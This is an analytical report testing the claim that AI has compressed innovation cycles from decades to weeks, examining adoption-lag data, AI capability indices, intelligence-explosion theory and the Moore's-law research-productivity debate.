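# Has AI shortened innovation cycles from decades to weeks, and does the speed-up feed itself?

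## The claim, and the different lengths of time it compares

An innovation cycle is roughly the time a new technology takes to get from an idea to a finished product, or from a finished product to the people who use it. Writers on business and on artificial intelligence (AI) often claim that these cycles once lasted decades, now last weeks, and will keep shrinking because AI helps to build better AI. This combines a historical claim, that cycles have shortened from decades to weeks, with a claim about mechanism, that each speed-up brings about the next. Either could be true without the other. Cycles might have shortened for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI might be speeding up its own development while most of the economy changes at its old pace.

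Business writing usually doesn't distinguish between the two. The futurist Jim Carroll, in *The End of Enduring Advantage*, a 2025 set of slides, writes of "compressed innovation cycles" and promises to explain a move "from decades to days". In the accompanying post, he describes AI as the new catalyst that will massively accelerate the trend. He says he assembled his thoughts with Google's Gemini, then had Anthropic's Claude explore the same topic, and found it interesting how far the two agreed. Both models learned from much the same public text, so their agreement is weak evidence for the claim and mostly shows how common it is.

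*Tech Trends 2026*, a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, gives figures for the claim. The telephone took 50 years to reach 50 million users and the internet took seven, while a leading generative AI tool reached about twice that number in two months. Deloitte's *A new blueprint for technology*, which announces the report, attributes the speed-up to a "flywheel effect", in which better technology enables more applications, which generate more data, which attracts investment, which pays for better infrastructure. This loop doesn't include AI research, whereas people in the AI field who speak of a self-feeding speed-up usually mean that AI systems do part of the research that leads to their successors.

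### Three lengths of time

People use "innovation cycle" for at least three different lengths of time, so comparing "decades" with "weeks" requires knowing which one each figure measures.

| Length of time | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | Invention of a technology | First use in a given country, firm or group | How fast do new technologies reach people? |
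| Development cycle | Start of work on a product or model | Product or model ready for use | How fast can a team make something new? |
| Release interval | Release of one version | Release of the next version | How often does something new come out? |

These can differ widely for the same product. A carmaker that needs five years to design a car can still release a new one every year if five teams start a year apart. Its development cycle is five years and its release interval is one year. Neither number measures how soon households in a given country will start to own cars.

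The "decades" in the claim are normally adoption lags or something close to them. Deloitte's 50 years for the telephone extend past the first use to the fifty-millionth user, but they still describe how a technology spreads. Deloitte seems to start counting near the telephone's invention, but for the AI tool it seems to start at the launch of a finished product, which people could open on phones and computers they already owned. Carroll instead writes of business models that used to last for decades, and of waves of innovation that shortened from 60 years (1785–1845) to 30 years (1990–2020). Taken at face value, those waves halved in length over about two centuries, a much smaller change than a fall from decades to days.

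The "weeks" usually come from the dates of AI releases. The research institute Epoch AI combines each model's test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and tracks which model has the highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders through June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. The telephone's 50 years are roughly 370 times as long, but that ratio has no useful meaning because it divides the time a technology took to spread by the time between two releases.

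Epoch AI's figure differs from a single company's release interval because the next record may come from any laboratory. If one laboratory needs twelve months to develop a model and has no rivals, the lead passes to a new model once a year. If six laboratories each need twelve months, start two months apart, and each beat the previous record, the lead changes every two months, although nobody works any faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats the short leads as a sign of fiercer competition, which seems a sounder reading than faster development.

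Some of the changes were also between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI is unlikely to have developed from nothing in that time. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, however small, and refits the index from time to time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it scored 161.0 against 161.3 for the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro. Another third of a point would have counted as a change of leader, even though each score had an uncertainty range of more than ten points.

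The mistake is easy to catch by checking whether both figures measure the time between the same kinds of events. If they don't, a fair comparison requires replacing one of them. For example, one could compare the adoption lag of AI with that of the telephone, or the development cycle of a recent model with that of an earlier one.

### The history of the self-feeding idea

The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begins his chronology of the mechanism with the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

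Good's conclusion needs a further premise, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers later named this the proportionality thesis. To see why it is needed, suppose that the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, that this successor manages a gain of 5 points, the next one 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good on similar grounds in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or another input runs short.

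In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) applied the idea to all technology and to biological evolution. In his account, each stage of progress produces more capable methods, which people use to create the next stage. As a process becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, and this second loop speeds up growth further. He estimated that "paradigm shift times are halving every decade". By a paradigm shift he meant a change of approach, such as a new way of building computers. He put the time for one in 2001 at a few years. If that was four years, halving every decade would reduce it to between eight and nine months in 2026. That is still much longer than weeks, though Kurzweil added that the acceleration was itself speeding up.

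Eliezer Yudkowsky did the most to spread the phrase "recursive self-improvement". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) moved the debate from whether a machine could improve itself to how much it would gain by doing so, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. While *k* stayed below 1, each small withdrawal of the control rod raised the neutron level to a new steady value. At a *k* of 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the operators shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

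Yudkowsky described three cases for AI, and attached an argument to each:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Many computing problems demand exponentially more processing for each equal step in performance, so a machine that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** The world economy is already full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AI would join that process and gradually raise the growth rate.
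- **Explosion (*k* far above 1).** Human beings could never use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains. A machine could do the equivalent, so its growth should be much steeper than anything in human history.

He offered the reactor only as a simple process to start from, not as evidence about AI. He also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general speed-up of the economy or of technology. People who make the popular claim about innovation cycles blur this distinction when they take a speed-up in AI as proof of a speed-up everywhere.

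The phrase has since taken on several meanings. In a note about their paper, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, observe that some writers use it whenever models contribute at all to making better models. Others require full autonomy. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic used it for a system that designs and develops its own successor, and wrote that "we are not there yet". In the broad sense of AI helping to make better AI, recursive self-improvement has been under way for some time. Saying that it "has begun" therefore tells readers very little unless the speaker also says how much of the work AI does.

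### Four things that people confuse

A savings account helps separate four ideas that people often merge in these debates. Someone deposits 1,000 dollars and makes no further deposits. Each year the bank adds the interest to the balance, and the next year it pays interest on the larger sum.

A savings account that earns compound interest is already a **feedback loop**, a process whose output becomes a later input. At a fixed rate of 5 per cent, the balance doubles about every 14 years. The yearly gain in dollars keeps rising while the percentage growth stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies arguably have feedback effects, so finding one in AI settles little.

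Now the bank raises the rate to 10 per cent and leaves it there. The doubling time drops to about seven years and stays at seven, which is a **one-off speed-up**. An AI tool that doubled every researcher's output, and then got no better, could cause at most this kind of change.

**Self-sustaining acceleration** is like a bank account whose interest rate rises as the balance grows. If the bank adds one percentage point to the rate every time the balance doubles, the doublings take roughly 14 years, 12 years, 10 years and so on, with no new deposits. An owner who pays in more each year can also make the balance grow ever faster, even at a fixed rate, but that acceleration comes from the deposits. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call acceleration self-sustaining only if AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. AI companies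 have been adding researchers and chips every year, so faster improvement in their models could come from those added inputs.

An **intelligence explosion**, in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use, is capability growing without limit in finite time. For a bank balance to grow this way, the bank would have to raise the interest rate continuously, in proportion to the balance: 5 per cent on 1,000 dollars, 10 per cent on 2,000, 20 per cent on 4,000. The first doubling then takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. No real quantity can grow without limit, so in practice the term describes growth that follows this path until something outside the loop stops it. Under the milder contract, with one extra percentage point for each doubling, the balance stays finite at every date. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would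 remain finite, so by this definition he predicted an acceleration but not an explosion.

### The parts of the AI loop

In AI's version of the loop, researchers look for better training methods, which let a developer train a more capable model on the same chips. That model then helps researchers look for the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues track the methods through **algorithmic efficiency**, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

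**Compute** means computer processing, which AI companies divide between three uses. Training compute is used to build the final models, experimental compute to test ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including those that assist the researchers. Any of these can become a **bottleneck**, an input that limits the whole process however much the others grow. If every new idea needs a week-long experiment and the company has no spare chips, a better assistant mostly adds to the ideas waiting to be tested.

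Whether the loop can keep itself going depends on how quantities like these three combine. **Research uplift** is the amount of research done with AI help divided by the amount that would be done without it. If 100 researchers with AI do what 150 would do alone, the uplift is 1.5. An **elasticity** is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by one per cent and the others stay fixed. The **return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, when progress is steady. If efficiency grew by 30 per cent a year and effort by 20 per cent, the return would be 1.5.

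### Two yardsticks for AI progress

Any test of the mechanism also needs a measure of how capable a model is. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then solve nearly everything, so their scores no longer distinguish them. The ECI gets around this by combining more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, using models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one to work out how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

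ECI points can be used to compare the pace of improvement in different periods. For example, Epoch AI gives a pace of 14 points a year for the best models since September 2024. The points have no natural unit, so a model with 160 points is not "twice as good" as one with 80.

METR's **time horizon** uses human working time to measure the difficulty of tasks that AI models can complete. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to their success rates. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model runs, and an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the model can take over any eight-hour working day. People who see the horizon double in a few months sometimes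 report that "AI development now takes months", which confuses how quickly the difficulty of achievable tasks is rising with how long a development cycle takes.

### The order of the tests

This report begins with how long earlier technologies took to develop and spread. It then examines earlier technologies that helped improve themselves, because they show how an undisputed feedback loop behaves. Both provide a baseline for the evidence on AI. That evidence covers how much AI speeds up AI researchers' work and whether models improve faster as a result, since faster work does not necessarily mean faster progress. The report uses these measurements to calculate whether the loop can sustain itself. Even if it can, two questions remain: which bottlenecks might slow or stop it, and whether faster AI research shortens cycles in medicine, manufacturing or other fields to which people apply the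 claim.

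## Setting the baseline: how long earlier technologies took to develop and spread

To set a fair baseline, a researcher has to choose one interval to measure, such as the adoption lag, and define the events that start and end it. They then have to apply those definitions to every technology, including those that spread slowly or failed.

Estimates of how long the zip fastener took to catch on depend on the starting event. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, date its first patent to 1893 and the patent for the modern version to 1913, while sales took off only in the 1930s. The zip therefore took about 40 years to catch on if we count from the first patent, or about 20 from the second. Both figures are defensible, but choosing the earlier date makes past innovation look slower.

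### How long countries waited

Much of the research on adoption lags builds on the work of the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. An earlier draft (2008) gives a mean of 47 years and a median of 35, and explains the method in detail.

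Few countries recorded when their first car or telegraph arrived, but many kept yearly figures on use, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of cars. Comin and Hobijn infer the date of arrival from the shape of these figures. When a technology is new to a country, firms there use only a few versions of it, and each additional version raises use a great deal. As the versions accumulate, each new one adds proportionally less, so growth slows. In simplified form, their equation is:

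ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T) + terms for national income

Here *t* is the current year and *T* is the year in which the technology arrived. The last part of the curve, *c*·ln(*t* − *T*), adds *c*/(*t* − *T*) to yearly growth. If *c* is 1, it adds 10 per cent a year ten years after arrival and 2 per cent after fifty. The more sharply a country's growth is slowing, the more recently the technology probably arrived there. Comin and Hobijn estimate *b* and *c* from American data, then look for the *T* that best fits the data for each of the other countries. Subtracting the year of invention from *T* gives the adoption lag.

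For steam and motor ships, the lag is counted from 1788, the year of the first American patent for a steamboat design. The arrival years estimated from the curves are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, which gives lags of 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. None of these years marks an actual first voyage. Japan's estimate needs particular caution because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet, and the equation therefore fits its figures badly.

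Comin and Hobijn also discarded a little under a third of their 1,278 pairs of country and technology, because the curve implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention. Some of these failures were due to noisy records, civil wars, or records that began long after the technology had arrived. Comin and Hobijn note that poor countries often lack usable estimates for the oldest technologies, which tended to spread most slowly. The true average lag may therefore be longer than 45 years.

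Newer technologies reached countries faster. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the speed-up began long before personal computers or the internet. Other work by the same researchers dates it later. An earlier study by Comin and Hobijn reported that diffusion had sped up markedly since the Second World War. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. The results needn't conflict, because a technology can reach countries sooner without their levels of use converging faster afterwards. By any of these estimates, the speed-up began decades before modern AI.

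*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) updates the estimates to cover 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. It was written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks. Ten of the technologies are listed below, each with the event from which its lag is measured.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Average adoption lag (years) |
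|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | First US patent for a steamboat design, 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | First regular railway service, 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | Alexander Graham Bell's invention, 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | Gottlieb Daimler's first motor vehicle, 1885 | 39 |
| Passenger aviation | The Wright brothers' first flight, 1903 | 28 |
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 |
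| Personal computers | First computer with a microprocessor, 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | Introduction of its basic protocol, TCP/IP, 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 |

The lags get shorter down the table, but not steadily. Solar power took twice as long to reach the average country as passenger aviation had half a century earlier. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, policy support and how easily a technology scales up may explain why renewable energy spread more unevenly than digital technology. A table of only phones and software would show a much smoother acceleration.

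### Arrival and depth of use

An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, even if hardly anyone there can afford it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore measured arrival and depth of use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They modeled each country's use of a technology as a curve that rises over time. Later arrival shifts the curve to the right, and lighter use at the same number of years after arrival lowers it. They found that poor countries' adoption lags converged with those of rich countries, while the gap in how intensively the two groups used the technologies widened.

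Lags in advanced and developing economies have converged, according to trend lines that Fink and colleagues fitted to inventions from before 1990. The lines imply a typical lag of 37 years in advanced economies and 84 in developing ones for an invention from 1820, compared with 14 and 16 years for one from 1990. But developing economies still use the average technology about half as intensively as advanced economies, and cars about a quarter as intensively.

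Mobile networks seem to be an exception, because by the same measure developing economies use 4G more intensively than advanced ones. But the data on 2G, 3G and 4G measure how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The data are therefore good evidence that networks spread quickly, but much weaker evidence about use.

### Electric motors in American factories

Even within a single rich country, a technology can be available for decades before it does much for the economy. The economic historian Paul David made this point about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). His account starts with the incandescent lamp in 1879 and Thomas Edison's power stations in New York and London in 1881. Around 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach 50 per cent.

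The delay came from how steam-powered factories worked. According to a History News Network article, manufacturers linked an entire production line to one huge steam engine. They stacked the factory on several floors around it, and the drive belts all ran at the same speed. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, even if that meant moving materials back and forth. Manufacturers who only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor kept the belts and the awkward layout, so output barely changed.

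Manufacturers then tried smaller motors, each driving a group of machines. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, run each at a suitable speed and stop one without stopping the rest. Devine (1983) traces this change between 1880 and 1930 in *From Shafts to Wires*. He concludes that it saved energy, but that the greater benefit was more output from the same capital and labour.

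To get that benefit, however, a manufacturer had to redesign the factory and often build a new one. The owner of a sound steam-powered building had good reason to wait until it wore out. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) date the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the period after the First World War, almost four decades after the first power stations. They link it to the new kind of factory, which needed less fixed capital and raised output per worker across many industries. Changes in management and the economic conditions of the 1920s also contributed.

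How long electricity took to spread in America depends on the milestone used. It reached customers almost immediately, supplied a twentieth of factory power after about 20 years, and supplied half of it and sped up productivity growth after about 40. Better motors alone could have shortened the delay only a little, because much of that time went into rebuilding factories.

### Launching, copying and replacing products

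Adoption lags don't measure whether companies became faster at making new things, and the evidence on that is thinner and more mixed. Kohli and colleagues wrote in 1999 that development cycles had been "decreasing dramatically in many industries", but they relied on earlier research for this, and their own data begin only when development ends. Long historical records of development cycles seem to be scarce, partly because companies seldom publish when they started work on a product.

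Kohli and colleagues measured the "incubation time" between finishing an invention and selling it in noticeable numbers. They looked at 32 household products in the United States, from the vacuum cleaner to the cellular phone, and used the year of the last patent filed before launch as the end of development. The average incubation time was 8.3 years. The electric knife went on sale in the year it was invented, while the dishwasher, invented in 1889, did not go on sale until 1912.

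The wait before launch hardly changed over the century. Its correlation with the year of launch was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The time from launch to peak sales did get shorter, with a correlation of −0.61. Whether innovation appears to have sped up therefore depends on which of these periods is measured.

Kohli and colleagues list many reasons for the wait, and most have little to do with how quickly engineers work. Manufacturers have to set up production and distribution. Some products aren't useful until other things are built, such as transmission towers for mobile phones. Customers may wait for the price to fall. Drugs have to go through legally required tests.

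Competitors, on the other hand, became much faster at copying. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long the first seller of a new product had the market to itself. For 46 major product innovations, this period fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86, a tenfold reduction and the steepest of any measure here. The first seller's head start could shrink this much even if every firm still needed five years to develop a product, as long as rivals began work as soon as they heard about it instead of decades later.

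People who believe in shorter cycles also tend to assume that companies replace their products ever more quickly. Barry Bayus, a marketing researcher, examined this belief in *Are Product Life Cycles Really Getting Shorter?* (1994) and later tested it on desktop computers, an industry with a reputation for speed. He measured how long models introduced between 1974 and 1992 stayed on the market. INFORMS's *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998) reports that he found no shortening in the lives of the models or the technologies inside them. Manufacturers had not systematically shortened the lives of products in their own ranges either.

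Bayus traced part of the confusion to the word "product", which industry observers used in different senses. One observer may mean desktop computers in general, while another means a single model. He also found that newer manufacturers mostly sold machines based on existing technology and withdrew them sooner than established firms did. The arrival of new firms can therefore lower the average time a model stays on the market, even if no company changes its schedule. For example, if ten established firms keep their models for three years and ten new firms arrive that keep theirs for one, the average drops from three years to two.

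### Mobile phones with three start dates

The choice of a start date can change a trend, as the mobile phone data of Fink and colleagues show. They find that lags shrank by 0.92 per cent for each later year of invention before 1990, and by 5.7 per cent, about six times as fast, after 1990. But the only inventions after 1990 in their data are three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), so the difference is not strong evidence of a recent acceleration.

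Adding the average lag to each start date gives the average year of arrival. One can then recalculate the lags from other starting points:

| Technology | Average year of arrival | Lag from its own start date | Lag from the launch of 2G (1991) | Lag from the first call on a portable cellphone (1973) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cellphones | 1987 | 14 | – | 14 |
| 2G | 1999 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| 3G | 2008 | 7 | 17 | 35 |
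| 4G | 2011 | 2 | 20 | 38 |

The lag for 4G is 2, 20 or 38 years, depending on the start date. Across generations, the lags fall from 14 years to 2 if each generation has its own start date, but rise if all are measured from either of the fixed dates. Later generations necessarily arrive longer after a fixed date such as 1973, so the rise doesn't show that mobile technology slowed down. The fall comes from treating each upgrade as a new invention, so it isn't good evidence of a general speed-up either.

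Older technologies aren't split into generations this way. Steam and motor ships form a single entry that starts in 1788, although diesel ships appeared more than a century later. Diesel ships would very probably have a much shorter lag if they had their own start date. A consistent researcher would either split old technologies into generations too or treat mobile telephony as one invention with a lag of 14 years. The second choice would leave no inventions after 1990 in the data, so the data would show no acceleration after that year. Counting every new AI model as a new technology divides the recent past even more finely.

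The mobile figures also measure the lag between different events. For the first cellphones, the lag starts with a trial call and is based on the number of users. For 2G, 3G and 4G, it starts with a commercial launch and is based on the number of people within reach of a signal. The later start and earlier end both shorten the lag. The estimates are also fragile, because Fink and colleagues had to discard 87 of their 110 for 2G. Their abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, but the only two in the data average 7 and 2 years.

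Start dates can be uncertain even for a single invention. Kohli and colleagues date the personal computer to 1962, while Comin and Hobijn and Fink and colleagues date it to 1973. The personal computer reached the average country around 1987, so the lag was either 25 years or 14. The lag for passenger aviation was 28 years, so the personal computer's was either three years shorter or half as long.

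### Technologies that are slow, unfinished or forgotten

Recent technologies can appear to spread quickly because the slowest countries haven't adopted them yet. The data of Fink and colleagues end in 2023, so the longest possible lag for 4G, invented in 2009, is 14 years. Countries that adopt it later will raise the average, but they aren't counted yet. For steamships, the data can include lags of two centuries.

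The household products studied by Kohli and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Nine of them went on sale after 1970. Five, including the pocket calculator and the food processor, had reached peak sales by 1992, when the data end, after an average of 8.8 years. Sales of the other four had not yet peaked, although the video recorder and the personal computer had been on sale for 17 years, and the CD player and the cellular phone for nine. Even if all four had peaked in 1992, the average for the nine products would have been 10.7 years. Leaving these four out makes recent products seem to reach peak sales sooner than they did, and probably exaggerates the −0.61 correlation.

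One remedy is to compare only technologies that have had a long time to spread. The first five entries in the table of adoption lags, from ships to passenger aviation, have all had at least a century. Their average lags still fall from 119 years to 28, so unfinished cases can't explain the whole trend.

Lists of "years to 50 million users", such as Deloitte's, have this problem and several others. They cover well-known technologies, and recent technologies become well known by spreading quickly, so 3D television never appears. Slow technologies from the past do appear, because they have had time to succeed. The lists also tend to omit solar power, which at 56 years would break the pattern of faster adoption.

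The threshold of 50 million users also gets easier to reach as the world's population grows. Fifty years after the telephone was invented, the world had about two billion people, and 50 million users were 2.5 per cent of them. In 2022, with eight billion people, 50 million was about 0.6 per cent. A fixed share of the population would make the comparison fairer.

Academic studies have a similar bias. Kohli and colleagues included only successful products, explaining that data on failures are harder to find. Agarwal and Gort could measure a head start only if a rival eventually appeared. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri, chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted.

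A better measure would be the share of all products launched in a given decade that reached, say, a tenth of households within ten years. Failures would then lower the figure for the decade in which they launched. Products from every decade would have the same ten years to spread, so recent ones would have no advantage. The hard part is finding a complete list of launches, because sales records for failed products are often missing.

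### How much cycles shortened before modern AI

The oldest part of the popular claim is well supported for adoption lags. Fink and colleagues fitted a trend line to inventions before 1990, and on it the typical lag falls from about 70 years for an invention from 1820 to about 15 for one from 1990. The lag halves roughly every 75 years, far more slowly than the halving every decade that Kurzweil estimated for paradigm shifts. The head start that Agarwal and Gort measured halved about every 25 years and had shrunk by nine tenths by 1986.

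All of this happened long before current AI systems, so AI can't have caused it. Not everything sped up. The time between invention and launch for American household products was about the same at the end of the period as at the beginning, and desktop computer models stayed on sale as long in the early 1990s as before. The largest declines were in how long technologies took to reach new countries and how long rivals took to copy them. These declines don't show that companies developed products faster, and none of these times had fallen to weeks.

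Adoption lags were already shrinking, so a case that AI has shortened them must show a break from that trend. The percentage trend of Fink and colleagues is a more sensible benchmark than the straight-line trend. On the straight-line trend, lags would keep falling by 4.3 years per decade from the personal computer's 14 years and reach zero for inventions of about 2006, and Comin and Hobijn themselves note that this can't go on forever. The percentage trend implies that an invention of 2022 would take about 11 years to reach the typical country. Only a clearly shorter lag, measured between the same kinds of start and end points, would suggest that something had changed.

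## Checking the precedents: earlier technologies that helped to improve themselves

Computers have helped engineers design better computers for half a century. As solar panels got cheaper, people bought more of them, and the increased production lowered prices further. For most of human history, larger populations came up with more inventions, which let the land feed still larger populations. All three are feedback loops, and they have run long enough to show whether such a loop makes progress keep accelerating.

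To find out whether a technology helped to improve itself, one has to identify which of its outputs were used to improve it, then check whether the doubling time got shorter. A graph of the total is misleading because each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined, so the curve always seems to rise sharply in the most recent years, even if the doubling time has never changed.

### How computers came to design computer chips

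Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Engineers still drew chips largely by hand. Draughtsmen drew the layout hundreds of times larger than the chip, technicians cut it into sheets of red film, and a camera shrank the result to make the masks used to print the circuit on silicon. Engineers found some errors only when the first chips arrived from the factory.

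Computers took over much of this work in stages:

1. In the 1970s, engineers increasingly simulated circuits on large computers before making them. Programs such as SPICE, from the University of California, Berkeley, calculated the voltages and currents, so engineers could correct many errors without paying for a trial chip.
2. Other programs placed the components, routed the wires between them and checked the layout against the factory's rules.
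3. From the 1980s, engineers began to describe what a chip should do in a specialised language, and software translated the description into a circuit.
4. Manufacturers put the new chips into faster computers, which could run such programs on larger designs.

Engineers use computers to design the chips for new computers, and they could no longer do this work by hand. A draughtsman who drew one transistor per second would need more than 300 years to draw a chip with ten billion.

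Design software mainly affects what engineers can build from the transistors they have. The number that fit on a chip depends on manufacturing, where computers also help, for example by calculating how to distort a mask so that the light passing through it prints the intended shape. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He eventually changed this to every two years, and the pattern became known as Moore's law. If the loop had accelerated progress, the time between doublings should have kept shrinking.

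### Eighteen times the effort for the same pace

Computer chips help engineers design better chips, but the research needed to keep improving them has still grown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) finds that doubling the density of chips, as Moore's law describes, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A 2017 version of the paper, under the same title, sets out the calculation for 1971 to 2014.

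They took the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the average income of men with a college degree. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have paid for, which they call research effort. Their equation is:

growth rate of chip density = research productivity × research effort

A doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 35 per cent a year, with continuous compounding. If effort in 1971 counts as 1, productivity, which is growth divided by effort, was 35. By 2014 effort had risen to 18 and growth was still about 35 per cent, so productivity had fallen to 1.9, halving roughly every ten years.

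The loop may still have been strong. Suppose better computers let each researcher achieve ten times as much in 2014 as in 1971. Combined with the 18-fold rise in research effort, that would have multiplied research capacity by 180. Since growth stayed the same, each further percentage point would have become 180 times harder to achieve, compared with 18 times if the computers hadn't helped at all. The study can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the combined result, but in both, rising difficulty cancelled out the added effort and any gains from better computers.

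One can also estimate how much the loop would have achieved without the extra researchers. Moore's law went through about 21 doublings in this period, so each took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, and if difficulty depends only on the density already reached, the first doubling would still have taken two years, but the tenth nearly seven. By 2014 chips would have been about a thousand times as dense as in 1971, instead of more than two million times. Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that stable growth has required more and more research in industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors.

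Chip makers could afford that research largely because better chips attracted more buyers. Even with this second feedback loop, the doubling time stayed constant rather than getting shorter. As Bloom and colleagues note, research programmes often treated Moore's law as a target, so companies may have spent just enough to keep up with it. That could explain the steady pace, but not why maintaining it took more and more money.

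### Disputes over the factor of 18

The size of the increase depends on which research counts. Using each firm's patents to estimate how much of its research concerned semiconductors gives only an 8-fold increase. Halving the weight of conglomerates and of some makers of other chips gives a 26-fold increase. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, but this mostly reflects the growth of a start-up, since Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research.

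The most detailed criticism is an online essay from 2021 by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They start with the 8-fold increase and reduce it further:

- They suppose that half of the relevant patents now concern other products, such as solar cells and sensors. This leaves a 4-fold increase.
- They suppose that the most talented engineers moved to software, so that the average semiconductor researcher has a quarter as many ideas. This leaves no increase at all.
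- They suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies make it twice as hard to have ideas and get them into production. Effort, adjusted for all this, has now halved.

Guzey and colleagues call this a hypothetical exercise and find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The assumption about talent matters most, because it divides the figure by four and each of the other two halves it. Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for talent by measuring spending instead of the number of researchers, since less able researchers should earn less. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. In 1976, for example, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak earned 25,000 dollars as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only about 1.2 times the average for men with a degree.

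This is a fair objection to the figure's precision, but only a very large drop in talent would remove the whole increase. In a response printed with the essay, Bloom and his co-authors ask whether anyone really believes that the same number of equally good researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. The assumption about ageing companies doesn't help the case for acceleration either, because a feedback loop has to overcome whatever slows research down, whether physics or bureaucracy.

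Guzey and colleagues also object to the study's measure of output, in which each idea raises density by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues answer that ideas have no natural unit, and that their evidence is about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection therefore weakens the study's title more than its use here, because acceleration is about growth rates.

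A harder problem is that ideas may run out in one field while new fields open. Bloom and colleagues find that across the whole American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. They measure output by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital can't explain. Guzey and colleagues point out that this measure fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Total factor productivity also reflects recessions and badly allocated resources, so the economy-wide result is much less convincing than the one for chips.

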